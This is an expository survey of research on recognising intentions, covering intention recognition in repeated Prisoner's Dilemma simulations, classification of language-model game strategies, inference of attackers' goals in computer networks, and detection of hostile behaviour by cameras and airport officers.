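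An observer can sometimes protect itself and gather evidence about another agent's intention at the same time. In Pereira and Han's example, a fox praises a crow, who can't tell from his actions whether he wants her cheese or her tree, because both plans begin with praise and continue with her singing. Refusing to sing would keep her safe but wouldn't show her which he wants. Instead, she can hide or eat the cheese, then sing and watch him. If he comes closer, she concludes that he wants the tree and flies off. If he does nothing or walks away, she concludes that he wanted the cheese.

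The test works only if the crow can get away before the fox hurts her and the fox doesn't know she is testing him. A fox who wanted the tree and knew about the test could walk away and come back later, and the crow would wrongly conclude that he had only wanted the cheese.

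## Whether recognising intentions helps agents cooperate

Many agents do better by working together than by guarding against each other, but cooperation is risky because the other agent may accept help and give nothing back. An agent that could recognise which others intended to return a favour could help only those agents. Han, Pereira and several colleagues have tested this idea in simulations of the Prisoner's Dilemma game.

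### The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma

Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will choose. In a simple version, cooperating costs a player 1 point and gives the other player 3. The table shows what a player earns:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 2 | −1 |
| Player defects | 3 | 0 |

A player earns one more point by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other player does. But both players earn more if they both cooperate (2 points each) than if they both defect (0 points each). Game theorists call the four payoffs temptation (T, here 3), reward (R, 2), punishment (P, 0) and the sucker's payoff (S, −1). Any game with T > R > P > S is a Prisoner's Dilemma. The repeated version also requires 2R > T + S, so that players can't do better by taking turns to exploit each other.

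If the players will meet again, defecting now may cost them the other's cooperation later. Four strategies appear in most research on the repeated game:

- Always cooperate.
- Always defect.
- Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move.
- Win-stay-lose-shift cooperates in the first round, repeats its last move if that earned T or R, and switches if it earned P or S.

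If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, they keep punishing each other in turn. Two win-stay-lose-shift players recover from such a mistake within two rounds, but a win-stay-lose-shift player facing a permanent defector cooperates every other round and loses a point each time.

Han and Pereira treat a strategy as an intention because a player who uses it intends to behave in that way. This stretches the word "intention", since a strategy is a rule for choosing the next move, and two players with the same goal of earning points may follow different rules. The observer in these studies infers something closer to a disposition than to a goal.

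### Judging a player by recent moves

Han, Pereira and Santos, in *Intention Recognition Promotes The Emergence of Cooperation* (2011), gave one kind of player a small version of the three-layer network. The other player's trust in the recogniser affects whether that player intends to cooperate, and this intention explains the player's recent moves. The recogniser cooperates if a cooperative intention is at least as probable as a hostile one. The calculation reduces to a simple test:

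s × (own cooperations − own defections) + (other's cooperations − other's defections) ≥ 0

The counts cover only the rounds that the recogniser remembers. The number *s*, between 0 and 1, reflects how strongly the recogniser expects others to repay its cooperation.

Suppose *s* is 0.2, the recogniser remembers two rounds, and the other player defects by accident after a long run of mutual cooperation. In those rounds, the recogniser has cooperated twice, and the other player has cooperated once and defected once. The sum is 0.2 × 2 + 0, or 0.4, so the recogniser cooperates again, whereas tit-for-tat would defect. A second defection in a row would make the sum −1.6, and the recogniser would defect.

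To see whether this strategy would spread, Han and colleagues simulated a population of 100 players who copy more successful players. If player A compares itself with player B, it adopts B's strategy with this probability:

1 / (1 + exp(−β × [B's payoff − A's payoff]))

The parameter β sets how strongly payoffs influence whether one player copies another. If B earns one point more per round, A copies B with probability 0.52 when β is 0.1 and 0.73 when β is 1. Players also switch to a random strategy, but so rarely that nearly everyone uses the same strategy most of the time. The aim is to find out which strategy that is.

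Each population in the table contained permanent cooperators, permanent defectors and one other strategy. Pairs played ten rounds on average. The first setting had a mistake rate of 1 per cent, a benefit of twice the cost, and a β of 0.1. The second had a mistake rate of 10 per cent, a benefit of three times the cost, and a β of 1.

| Third strategy | First setting: time using it | First setting: time defecting | Second setting: time using it | Second setting: time defecting |
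|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recogniser | 68% | 25% | 91% | 7% |
| Tit-for-tat | 54% | 40% | 10% | 86% |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 4% | 95% | 0% | 100% |

The recogniser also did best when all five strategies competed. Win-stay-lose-shift did much better in that test because it benefits when tit-for-tat players limit the number of defectors.

When no one makes mistakes, the recogniser plays exactly like tit-for-tat against permanent cooperators, permanent defectors and players like itself. Its advantage therefore comes from how it handles errors. A longer memory increases that advantage. Recognisers that remembered six or ten rounds defected less often against one another and cooperated less often with permanent defectors.

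This makes it hard to credit the result to intention recognition. The recogniser remembered at least two rounds, while its rivals remembered one. A player who counted recent moves and applied the test above would earn the same points without inferring intentions. The simulation shows that forgiving an occasional defection raises a player's score when players sometimes make mistakes, and that inferring intentions is one way to produce that behaviour.

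### Learning to identify strategies

A second model comes closer to recognising the other player's strategy. Han, Pereira and Santos, in *Corpus-based Intention Recognition in Cooperation Dilemmas* (2012), trained a recogniser on generated games played by the four standard strategies, in which 5 per cent of moves were mistakes. It multiplies the probabilities of the observed moves under each strategy, much as Han and Pereira's program did with Linux commands, and picks the most probable strategy. It correctly identified almost all permanent defectors, 86 per cent of permanent cooperators and 82 per cent of tit-for-tat players, but only 58 per cent of win-stay-lose-shift players.

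The recogniser then plays the move that earned the most against that strategy in the training games. It cooperates with tit-for-tat. It also cooperates with win-stay-lose-shift if both players made the same move in the previous round. It defects against permanent defectors, and against permanent cooperators because cooperators never retaliate.

The table shows its first six moves against each kind of player when nobody makes a mistake (C for cooperate, D for defect). The points are for ten rounds with the payoffs above.

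| Other player | Recogniser's moves | Other's moves | Recogniser's points | Other's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | C C D D D D | C C C C C C | 28 | −4 |
| Always defect | C D D D D D | D D D D D D | −1 | 3 |
| Tit-for-tat | C C D D C C | C C C D D C | 16 | 16 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | C C D D C C | C C C D C C | 19 | 15 |
| Another recogniser | C C D C C C | C C D C C C | 18 | 18 |

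By the third round, the recogniser has mistaken every cooperative player for a permanent cooperator, so it defects. It then sees which players retaliate. Two recognisers mistake each other for win-stay-lose-shift players because their own strategy isn't on the list. This mistake is harmless, since it leads both to cooperate.

Recognisers help to keep the population cooperative by exploiting permanent cooperators. Among tit-for-tat players who make no mistakes, permanent cooperators earn as much as everyone else and can become common by chance, which lets defectors exploit them. Among recognisers, permanent cooperators die out because they earn −4 while everyone else earns 18.

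Recognisers outperform permanent defectors only when there are enough of them. A single recogniser among permanent defectors earns −1 per game, while the defectors earn 0 from one another. If recognisers make up a share *q* of a large population, they earn 18q − (1 − q) on average and defectors earn 3q, so recognisers do better once *q* is above 1/16. If each game lasted only three rounds, *q* would have to be above 1/2.

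In one simulation, Han and colleagues started with 80 permanent defectors and 40 players of each other type. One of the other types was generous tit-for-tat, which sometimes cooperates after a defection and was missing from the recogniser's training games. The recogniser always won, and without it, permanent defectors won. This is some evidence that the recogniser can handle an unfamiliar strategy, although generous tit-for-tat is close to one in its training games.

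The result is less reliable when mistakes are common. At a mistake rate of 1 per cent, the recogniser did best against the four standard strategies. At 5 per cent, it did best only when payoffs had a weak effect on which strategies agents copied. When that effect was strong, win-stay-lose-shift did best.

Recognising intentions may also take time and effort, which can be modelled as points lost each round. In a population of only recognisers, permanent cooperators and permanent defectors, with no mistakes, recognisers could lose up to 0.7 points per round and still need to make up less than half the population to beat the defectors. When tit-for-tat and win-stay-lose-shift were present and players made mistakes 1 per cent of the time, win-stay-lose-shift replaced the recognisers as the loss neared about 0.1 points, the highest value tested. Cooperation survived because win-stay-lose-shift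 players cooperate with one another without losing points to recognition. Whether recognition is worthwhile therefore depends on which simpler strategies are present.

*Employing AI to Better Understand Our Morals* (2021) states that moral agents can maintain more cooperation with intention recognition than without it. The simulations support this for agents that meet in random pairs, copy successful agents and face a few rival strategies, but they don't establish how people came to understand each other. Han and colleagues were more cautious in 2012, saying that they wanted only a minimal model and did not claim that the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma is necessarily a good model of how human cooperation evolved.

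### Asking for a commitment when unsure

Strangers who meet only once have no past moves to judge each other by, but they can make an agreement. *Synergy between intention recognition and commitments in cooperation dilemmas* (Han, Santos and colleagues, 2015) describes a player who predicts the other's intention and acts on the prediction only if its confidence is above a threshold. Otherwise, the player pays to arrange a commitment. If the other player accepts, the proposer cooperates, and anyone who breaks the agreement must pay compensation. If the other player refuses, they don't play.

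Commitments create new kinds of free-riders. Some players accept an agreement and then defect, which benefits them if the compensation is low. Others cooperate only when someone else has paid to arrange the agreement, and they become dominant if arranging it costs too much.

An intermediate confidence threshold worked best. The model draws each prediction's confidence at random between 0 and 1 and makes accuracy proportional to it. If the two were equal, a player who acted on every prediction would be right half the time on average. One who acted only on predictions with a confidence above 0.8 would be right 90 per cent of the time on average, but would have to propose a commitment in four encounters out of five. The best threshold was lower when cooperation brought larger benefits or predictions were more accurate. Recognition added most to cooperation when agreements were expensive or hard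 to enforce.

A formula sets how often predictions in this model are right, so the model does not infer intentions from behaviour. It shows how useful a recogniser of a given accuracy would be, but not whether anyone could build one for strangers. A later model also suggests that knowing intentions helps agents cooperate. In *When agreement-accepting free-riders are a necessary evil for the evolution of cooperation* (2017), players who propose agreements can isolate defectors only with the help of players who merely accept agreements, unless everyone's intentions are clear beforehand.

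Experiments with people also provide some evidence. Han and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma cooperated significantly more when they could observe each other's intentions, because they could forgive accidental defections. In another experiment, people punished deliberate defection more severely than accidental defection. But the experimenters had made the intentions easy to see, so these results support the claim that knowing an intention helps but don't show how well people can infer one.

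### Players who change their strategy

Han and Pereira used generated games to test recognition separately from its effect on cooperation. They added three strategies to the standard four: generous tit-for-tat, a grim strategy that defects except after mutual cooperation, and "firm but fair", which defects only after the other player has exploited it. For training, they played each strategy ten times against every possible sequence of opposing moves in games of 5 to 10 rounds, with a 5 per cent mistake rate. This produced 20,160 games per strategy.

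When players kept the same strategy throughout, the program's single best guess was right more than 90 per cent of the time at a high enough confidence threshold. The opponent in the test games moved at random, which made the strategies easier to distinguish. Against an opponent who always cooperated, six of the seven strategies would cooperate in every round except by mistake, so no observer could tell them apart.

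In a second test, players could copy a more successful player's strategy after ten rounds and then played ten more. An observer who doesn't know that a player has changed strategy will still count the first ten moves as evidence about the new one. Precision rose by about 5 per cent when the program knew that a player had met someone it might copy and how their scores compared. It rose by about 15 per cent when the program also knew the other player's strategy.

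This evidence on changing intentions, which the Linux test could not provide, supports Han and Pereira's view that an observer should keep track of an agent's reasons. However, the conditions were very favourable, because the smallest possible lead was 5 points, which made copying more than 99 per cent certain, and the program used the same copying rule that had produced the games. An observer who knows whom a player might copy, who is ahead and how copying works can easily work out the new strategy.

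### Strategies in language models

Researchers have since applied this kind of recognition to large language models. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) had three models that are now old, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large, play ten-round games in English and Vietnamese. They trained several classifiers on generated games played by the four standard strategies. The best classifier, a neural network that processes moves in order, was about 94 per cent accurate when 5 per cent of moves were mistakes. They then applied it to the games between language models and kept only labels with a probability above 0.9.

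The published strategy results include Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of Haiku and add Llama 3.1 405B. Win-stay-lose-shift was the most common label for Llama (47 per cent) and GPT-4o (34 per cent). Claude's most common label was always cooperate (32 per cent). Mistral's was tit-for-tat (30 per cent), though its other three labels were nearly as common. The researchers had told the models to be cooperative or selfish, so the labels partly reflect those instructions.

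Language affected how much the models cooperated. In a three-player game in which each player could pay into a shared pot, models with cooperative instructions cooperated up to 29 percentage points more in English than in Vietnamese, though Mistral behaved almost identically in both. The effect on strategies is unclear because the main results, which cover five languages, link Arabic and Vietnamese to constant defection, while the appendix links constant defection to English and constant cooperation to Vietnamese.

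Huynh and colleagues state that such behaviour "does not reflect genuine intentions or internal goals", and attribute it to patterns from training combined with the game's incentives and context. They use "behavioural intention" to mean only a rule for choosing the next move from past moves, which leaves open whether an AI agent can have intentions in a fuller sense.

The method has a serious weakness even as a search for rules, because the classifier must choose one of the strategies it was given. Suppose a model cooperates for eight rounds with a partner who always cooperates, then defects in the last two because the game is about to end. None of the four strategies does this. Always cooperate and tit-for-tat would each need two mistakes to produce these moves. Win-stay-lose-shift would need only one, because after a successful defection in round nine it would defect again in round ten.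 If the four strategies were equally likely beforehand and the assumed mistake rate was 5 per cent, an ideal classifier would give win-stay-lose-shift a probability of 90.5 per cent, so the wrong label would pass the 0.9 filter.

A follow-up study suggests that this problem is common. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, ran 10,000 ten-round games with five newer models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Nano. They found that most players' moves did not exactly match any of the four rules. About 95 per cent of the tit-for-tat labels and 97 per cent of the win-stay-lose-shift labels went to play that matched none of the rules. The researchers therefore take a label to mean that a model's play resembles a strategy, not that the model is using it.

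Each of the five models chose moves that depended more on its own previous move than on its partner's, whereas tit-for-tat depends only on the partner's. Cooperation rates also changed when Han and colleagues multiplied every payoff by the same number, although this does not change the incentives. Grok 4.20 cooperated 27 per cent of the time at one scale and 91 per cent at another. A strategy inferred at one scale may therefore be a poor guide to what the same model will do at another.

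The follow-up also found that the Arabic and Chinese prompts described the payoffs as penalties but told the model to maximise its reward. A model that followed this instruction literally might defect or cooperate for reasons unrelated to language, so differences between these prompts and the others can't be attributed to language alone.

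## Whether an attacker's goal can be inferred inside a computer network

An intrusion detector raises an alert when it finds suspicious activity, such as a known attack pattern in network traffic. A single alert rarely shows the intruder's goal. Someone who scans a company's computers for weaknesses may intend to steal data, deface the website or just find out what is on the network. Each goal puts different machines at risk, so a defender who knew the goal would know what to protect next.

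There are also too many alerts to investigate one at a time. According to Yu and Frincke (2007), only 1 per cent of the alerts from most detectors at the time corresponded to distinct attacks. The others were false alarms, repeated warnings about the same attack, or the results of errors and faulty settings. *Forecasting Attacker Actions using Alert-driven Attack Graphs* (2024) still lists the volume of alerts among the most common problems for security analysts. An analyst who knows which alerts serve the same goal has fewer separate cases to examine. *Planning to Discover and Counteract Attacks* (Kichkaylo, Ryutov and colleagues, 2010) describes how the analyst then works out possible countermeasures and weighs drawbacks such as collateral damage before recommending one.

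### Inferring steps that nobody saw

Geib and Goldman gave their program for recognising hostile agents' plans a small library of hackers' plans. To steal data, a hacker scans the system, breaks in, gains full control, takes the data and deletes the traces. To vandalise a website, a hacker scans, breaks in, changes a page and deletes the traces. A third goal, gathering information, also involves a scan.

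One of the program's two ways of inferring unseen steps is to look for actions that could not have come first. For example, a hacker who is seen gaining full control of a system and then changing a web page must already have scanned the system and broken in. No single plan in the program's library includes both observed actions, so the program infers that the hacker is pursuing two goals.

The other way is to reason from effects. A hacker may be able to delete the logs unseen, but an administrator can easily notice that they are gone. Suppose the observer sees a break-in, later finds the logs deleted, and assumes that the hacker took at most three unseen actions. Two of these must be the scan and the deletion. The program finds nine possible sequences:

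| Third unseen action | Sequences | Goals that fit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | theft or vandalism |
| A second scan | 4 | any two goals at once |
| Gaining full control | 2 | theft |
| Changing a web page | 2 | vandalism |

The program rates theft and vandalism as equally likely. It has inferred two steps that nobody saw, but they don't help it choose between the two main goals.

The method needs a limit on the number of unseen actions, though Geib and Goldman suggest replacing the limit with a probability for each possible number. It also assumes that every report is true and in the right order, which they admit is doubtful when the agent is hostile. They illustrated the method with examples like this one but did not test it on records of attacks.

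### Combining alerts from a staged attack

Qin and Lee (2004), in *Attack Plan Recognition and Prediction Using Causal Networks*, object that Geib and Goldman's program works directly from raw alerts and very specific attacks, which requires a lot of computation. Their own program first merges duplicate alerts. It then lowers the priority of less important ones, such as alerts about an attack on a weakness the machine doesn't have, and links related alerts into chains.

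A chain of alerts breaks if the detectors miss a step. In one example, someone checks whether a machine is running and which services it offers. Later alerts show someone with full control of the same machine installing software for a flooding attack, but no alert shows how the intruder got in. In the program's library, an exploit comes between these two stages, so the program joins the chains and infers the missing exploit.

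The library consists of attack trees, which divide a goal into smaller goals. Some goals require all of their smaller goals, while others require only one. The program converts each tree into a Bayesian network and updates the probability of every goal as alerts arrive.

Qin and Lee tested the program on data from a staged worm attack, which DARPA, a US military research agency, provided for evaluating such systems. The data included many alerts unrelated to the attack. The table shows how the probabilities changed in one part of the network, where the attacker stole data from a database server.

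| Latest alert | Gets the data | Exports data | Steals and exports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer-overflow attack on the server | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Suspicious connection from another server | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Illegal file access | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Suspicious connection to an outside machine | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Export through a hidden channel | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.81 |

The program gave useful warnings about individual steps. After the first alert, it estimated a probability of 0.67 that the attacker would get data directly from the server, and the illegal file access followed. After the fourth alert, it estimated a probability of 0.71 for a transfer through a hidden channel, which also followed.

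The program was less useful for recognising the overall goal in time. A defender who waited for the probability of theft to pass 0.8 before disconnecting the server would have acted after data had started to leave. The four later alerts together multiplied the odds of theft by only about 3.3, although they included an illegal file access and a hidden transfer. Qin and Lee also don't report probabilities for rival goals, so the test doesn't show how well the program could distinguish between goals.

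### Following an intruder on a map of the network

An attack graph shows how an intruder could use one kind of access to gain another. The survey *Graph models for Cybersecurity* (2023) describes a version by Nanda and colleagues in which each point is a vulnerability and each arrow is an exploit that leads from one vulnerability to the next. All paths end at the vulnerability that achieves the attacker's goal. To predict which systems are at risk, a program matches alerts to these paths and checks how much of each path remains.

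Suppose an intruder controls an employee's laptop and may want either the payroll database or the company's source code. There are four shortest routes, each with three steps:

| Target | First step | Second step | Third step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll | gateway | personnel server | payroll database |
| Payroll | gateway | admin server | payroll database |
| Source code | gateway | admin server | code store |
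| Source code | gateway | build server | code store |

If the intruder takes over the gateway and then the admin server, both targets are one step away, so the defender has learned nothing about the goal. Taking over the personnel server instead of the admin server suggests that the goal is payroll. The intruder could still reach the source code, but in four steps in total instead of three. If the two goals were equally likely beforehand, weighting each by exp(−extra steps), as in the planning approach, gives payroll a probability of 73 per cent.

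The same detour would be stronger evidence if the agent were a person walking through a building. The person would have to go back to the gateway before trying another route, which would add two steps and raise the probability that payroll is the goal to 88 per cent. An intruder who takes over a second computer usually keeps control of the first, so a detour wastes less effort and is weaker evidence of the goal.

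A program can also learn the map from past alerts. The early-warning system in *Forecasting Attacker Actions using Alert-driven Attack Graphs* builds on SAGE, an earlier program that turns alerts into graphs of what attackers have done. The new system uses an unfinished path to predict only the attacker's next action, which may be a step towards several goals. Its test data came from a security testing competition, not an ordinary workplace.

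### Guessing the target after losing sight of the intruder

Sometimes a defender sees an intruder once and then loses track of them. *Towards Efficient Attack Tree Generation from Attack Graphs for Unobservable Target Analysis* (Eze, Ali and colleagues, 2026) ranks the possible targets using where the intruder was seen and how long ago. Its program scores each target with a weighted sum of three measures: how many connections it has (20 per cent), how quickly someone can reach it from elsewhere (30 per cent), and how valuable the defender considers it (50 per cent).

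The researchers tested the ranking on imaginary intruders in buildings. In a complex with 42 locations, the true target ranked first in one of five attack scenarios and in the top three in four of them. A random ranking would put it first 10 per cent of the time and in the top three 30 per cent of the time. However, ranking the targets by value alone did as well as the full method, so the successful guesses came mainly from the values the researchers had assigned to the rooms. In the scenario where the first choice was correct, the data centre's server room scored only slightly higher than an executive office, 0.50 against 0.49.

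Eze and colleagues also applied part of the method to a real map of 50 connected household and office devices, but they gave the program the target. About 90 per cent of the devices communicated through the same gateway, so the ranking would have chosen the gateway every time. The program only had to remove the parts of the map that could not matter to an attack on that target. Across ten imaginary attacks, it kept an average of about 6 per cent of the map. This could help a defender who already knows the target, but it is not evidence that the program could identify the target itself.

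### Using decoys to test the intruder

A defender can also act in ways that make the intruder reveal more. *Active Deception using Factored Interactive POMDPs to Recognize Cyber Attacker's Intent* (Shinde, Doshi and Setayeshfar, 2020) describes a program that does this on a honeypot, a decoy computer that contains nothing of value. The program has to find out whether the intruder wants to steal private data, alter data that a business depends on, or gain lasting control of the machine.

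At first, it is hard to tell from the system logs alone whether an intruder is looking for private files, business data or weaknesses. The program therefore puts out fake files and checks whether the intruder takes or alters them. It can also add known weaknesses and mislead the intruder about their level of access. It chooses among these actions based on the probability it assigns to each type of intruder and its estimate of what the intruder believes about the machine.

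Timing matters because each machine in the model should hold only one kind of valuable data. An intruder who finds both kinds will suspect a trap and leave. The researchers compared their program with two simpler defences in 30 simulated trials:

| Defence | Average steps before the intruder left | Longest visit |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses decoys as the attack proceeds | 5.90 | 9 |
| Only watches | 4.30 | 7 |
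| Puts out every decoy at the start | 3.26 | 5 |

The adaptive program often reached certainty about the intruder's type within six steps. Without decoys, most intruders left before the defender could form an accurate view of them. The researchers also ran the program on a real test computer against an automated attacker that used real exploits. It again did better than the simpler defences, though errors in interpreting the logs kept it from reaching full certainty.

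The tests favoured the program because every intruder was one of the three types on its list and followed the plan that the researchers had calculated for that type. A human intruder might have a different goal or search in a different order.

A suspicious intruder is also harder to test. When the defender's model assumed that the intruder gave decoys a 10 per cent chance, the intruder often left quickly. Turner, Guidetti and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive Model for Modelling Attacker Decision-Making in Cyber-Deception*, point out that most models of deception assume that the attacker has already decided to engage with the target. They propose a score for that earlier decision:

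(B − S) − R × (E − D)

B is the attacker's belief that the target is worth attacking, S is their doubt that it is genuine, R is how much they have investigated it, E is their experience with decoys, and D is the quality of the deception. Suppose B is 0.7, S is 0.5, E is 0.8 and D is 0.4. If R is 0, meaning the attacker has not investigated, the score is 0.2, which favours attacking. If R is 1, the score falls to −0.2, because an experienced attacker who looks closely is likely to recognise a poor decoy. Turner and colleagues plan to test the model in hacking competitions but have not yet reported any data.

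### Inferring an attacker's preferences from the logs

The three types of intruder in the honeypot study are a fixed list of candidate intentions. Shinde and Doshi (2025), in *Modeling Behavioral Preferences of Cyber Adversaries Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, try to do without such a list. They use inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour, to estimate how much an attacker cares about six things, including causing serious damage, erasing evidence and staying in the system for a long time. They hope these preferences will help identify attackers who change their tools.

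One method analyzes a computer's detailed record of its own activity after an attack. It traces everything connected to the break-in, such as files that the attacker's software created and programs that it started. It then matches parts of this record to known types of action. In one case, it reduced 469,094 recorded interactions to 17 actions by the attacker.

The data came from six attacks that a test team carried out on computers running Linux and FreeBSD during a DARPA exercise. Nobody had recorded the attackers' preferences, so Shinde and Doshi checked whether two versions of inverse reinforcement learning ranked the six preferences in a similar order. The rank correlation was 0.94 for four attacks, 0.82 for another and 0.77 for the last, where the agreement could have been due to chance.

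Agreement between the two methods is weak evidence that either is right, since both received the same actions and the same six possible preferences. The results also depend on how the researchers defined those preferences. For example, an attacker who contacts a control server counts as preferring "attributability", because the contact could help investigators identify the group. One who downloads tools counts as preferring "discoverability". Both preferences were among the strongest inferred in all six attacks. The attackers probably accepted the risk of being discovered and identified to achieve something else, although the results taken literally would mean that they wanted both.

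Shinde and Doshi also compared the inferred preferences with the known course of each attack and found them consistent. This result shows that the method can summarise what an attacker did. To show that it can also identify a group by its preferences, they would need to test it on several attacks by each of several known groups.

### Making the goal show sooner

An intruder who knows someone is watching can choose actions that keep several goals plausible. This is a problem for every method that infers goals from behaviour. Qin and Lee list distinguishing a deceptive plan from the real one as a challenge they had not solved. One response is to change the network so that intruders have fewer ways to hide their goals.

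*Goal Recognition Design* (Keren, Gal and Karpas, 2014) introduced worst case distinctiveness, a measure of how long a goal can stay hidden. It is the largest number of steps an agent can take along a shortest route to one goal while still being on a shortest route to another. In the paper's airport example, passengers walk from an entrance to one of two gates and can take up to four steps straight ahead before they have to turn left or right, so the measure is 4. A single well-placed barrier reduces it to 0, because passengers then have to choose a direction at once.

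The barrier does not lengthen the shortest route to either gate. Keren and colleagues require this of any change so that the design does not inconvenience people. They look for the fewest changes that achieve the greatest improvement.

In the small company network, the measure is 2. An intruder can take over the gateway and the admin server while both targets remain equally close. If the company removes the connection from the gateway to the admin server, these routes remain:

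- gateway, personnel server, payroll database
- gateway, build server, code store

Both targets are still three steps away, but an intruder taking a shortest route now reveals the goal on the second step instead of the third. The measure has fallen to 1, and the defender has one more step to protect the right machine.

For larger networks, a program can find the measure without listing every route. It models two agents that start together and have different goals, and subtracts a small amount from their total step count for each step they take together. A planner that minimizes this total will keep them together for as long as possible. The reduction has to be small enough that neither agent would take a longer route to get it. In the airport, where each gate is six steps away, a reduction of less than one-sixth of a step is small enough, because six reductions add up to less than one extra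 step. If there are more than two goals, the program repeats the calculation for each pair.

This first version of the method assumes that the observer sees every action. In the company network, removing the connection would not help if the defender could not detect an intruder on the personnel server or the build server. The defender would then learn the intruder's goal only when the intruder reached the target. The company would also need sensors on those servers.

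The method also assumes that agents take a shortest route, which is reasonable for most airport passengers but not for a hostile agent who knows about the design. An intruder willing to take extra steps can still keep both goals plausible for longer. The redesign may slow the intruder down or give the defender more chances to notice, but the measure no longer guarantees when the goal will become clear.

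### Evidence from networks in everyday use

There is little evidence about how well these methods would work against real intruders on a live network. The best available data come from staged attacks, test teams and competitions. Real attacks are hard to use as tests because the defender seldom learns what the intruder wanted. If an intruder gives up or the defender blocks them early, the record ends before the goal becomes clear. Shinde and Doshi describe the shortage of representative data on attackers' intentions as a known problem.

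A live network also has legitimate users whose work can look like an attack. Administrators scan computers for weaknesses, use accounts with full control and delete old logs. Shinde and colleagues avoided this difficulty by using a honeypot, which no employee has a reason to enter, and Shinde and Doshi avoided it by starting from attacks investigators already knew about. Qin and Lee included unrelated alerts, but they don't report how often their program found a hostile goal in harmless activity. Since intrusions are rare compared with ordinary work, an analyst would need that figure before relying on the program's conclusions.

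## Whether hostile intent can be seen in people's behaviour

A guard watching a street or an airport has the same difficulty as an analyst watching a company network, because nearly everyone in view is harmless and some harmless behaviour looks hostile. The guard also has less evidence, seeing only faces and movements, while a computer can log every command a user types. But there is more reason for the guard to recognise an intention early, because someone may be hurt if the guard waits for the attack.

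### Responding before the break-in

Since ordinary burglar alarms respond to the last step of a break-in, Han and Pereira want a home to respond to the first signs, such as a stranger who keeps staring at it. Once an intrusion seems likely, their program can warn the elderly residents, sound the alarm or call the police. It follows four rules:

1. It looks for a response only at night, and only if the intention recogniser reports that a stranger intends to break in.
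2. It doesn't warn residents who are ill and asleep.
3. If there is one intruder and it has detected no weapon, it prefers the alarm to the police, because the residents would find a police visit more disturbing.
4. If it has detected a weapon, it prefers the police to the alarm.

If the residents are ill and asleep and a single stranger has no visible weapon, the alarm is the only option left. If there are two such strangers, neither preference applies, so the program can't choose between the alarm and the police. The program also treats a stranger with a knife in a pocket as unarmed, because the third rule depends on what the program has detected.

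The first rule determines how early the program can respond. In Han and Pereira's other examples, the recogniser accepts an intention only if it is the most likely one. For the man at the gate, burglary became the most likely intention only once he had tried the latch, so the program would do nothing until then. Han and Pereira also suggest responding when burglary is among the most likely intentions. The program would then respond earlier, but most of the people it responded to would be waiting for friends.

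Han and Pereira offer the program as an illustration. They made up the situation and the rules, and didn't connect the program to cameras or try it on real visitors. The example therefore provides no evidence of how often the program would call the police about a neighbour.

### Known threats and unfamiliar behaviour

*Keyhole Adversarial Plan Recognition for Recognition of Suspicious and Anomalous Behavior* (Avrahami-Zilberbrand and Kaminka, 2014) distinguishes two kinds of behaviour that might concern a guard. Suspicious behaviour matches a plan the observer knows to be hostile, such as leaving a suitcase in a crowd and walking away. Anomalous behaviour matches none of the plans the observer considers normal.

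Looking for suspicious behaviour works best when people know what the threat looks like. In a fight, for example, people move their limbs fast and come unusually close to each other. But there are few recordings of attacks on airport terminals, and nobody can list in advance every way an attacker might behave. It is easier to describe what ordinary passengers do and flag everyone else. But an anomaly doesn't indicate any particular intention, since a passenger who has lost her passport may also behave unlike the others. People also don't agree on how to measure how far someone's behaviour is from normal, which makes it hard to match the response to the danger.

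To test their anomaly detector, Avrahami-Zilberbrand and Kaminka took the paths of people walking in real videos and added random errors to make 100 versions of each. The program learned one path as normal and then had to flag people who curved away from it or turned back. With the right tolerance for small deviations, it flagged every person who curved away and nobody who kept to the normal path. It took up to about two and a half seconds to flag everyone who turned back.

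They also used 164 real tracks of normal behaviour from a commercial camera system. The program wrongly flagged four of them, or about 2.4 per cent. At a station with 100,000 passengers a day, that rate would produce about 2,400 false alarms daily. The real data included only two examples of abnormal behaviour, one person who turned round and another who stood still for a long time. The program flagged both, but nothing suggests that either meant any harm.

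For suspicious behaviour, they apply their earlier method of ranking explanations by expected cost to the observer. Suppose a camera shows a passenger bending down. The program assigns a probability of 0.6 to her picking something up and 0.4 to her putting something down, perhaps to abandon it. Picking something up has a cost of 0 to the observer, and an abandoned bag has a cost of 10. The expected costs are therefore 0 and 4, so the program ranks putting something down first, even though it is less likely.

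However, when the innocent explanation has no cost, the threat will rank first no matter how unlikely it is, because even a one-in-a-million probability gives it an expected cost above zero. To decide whether to act, the observer also needs the cost of a false alarm, as in the earlier threshold calculation.

In another test, the method added up costs over time to find drivers who zigzagged between lanes. It caught all 100 simulated zigzagging drivers and wrongly flagged one of 100 safe ones. The simulation used the same simple model of driving as the recogniser, so real drivers would probably be harder to classify.

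Avrahami-Zilberbrand and Kaminka leave out people who know they are being watched. If a hostile person may be acting normally on purpose, the observer can't rule anyone out just for looking normal. The omission is serious for airports and stations, where anyone planning an attack would expect cameras and guards.

### Officers watching airport passengers

The largest body of field evidence comes from human observers. From 2007, the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) ran a programme called SPOT, in which officers looked for airport passengers who showed signs of stress, fear or deception. By 2012 it had about 3,000 officers at 176 airports. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed SPOT in *Aviation Security* (2013) and put its cost since 2007 at about $900 million.

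Officers worked in pairs and typically assessed a passenger in less than 30 seconds. They gave points for particular signs, and a passenger with enough points had to go through a pat-down, a bag search and a conversation. Officers called the police if the passenger's score rose past a second threshold or if they found something such as a forged document.

GAO analysed two years of referrals at 49 airports:

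| Stage | Passengers | Share of those referred |
|---|---|---|
| Officers referred them for extra screening | about 61,000 | 100% |
| Officers then referred them to the police | about 8,700 | 14% |
| Police arrested them | 365 | 0.6% |

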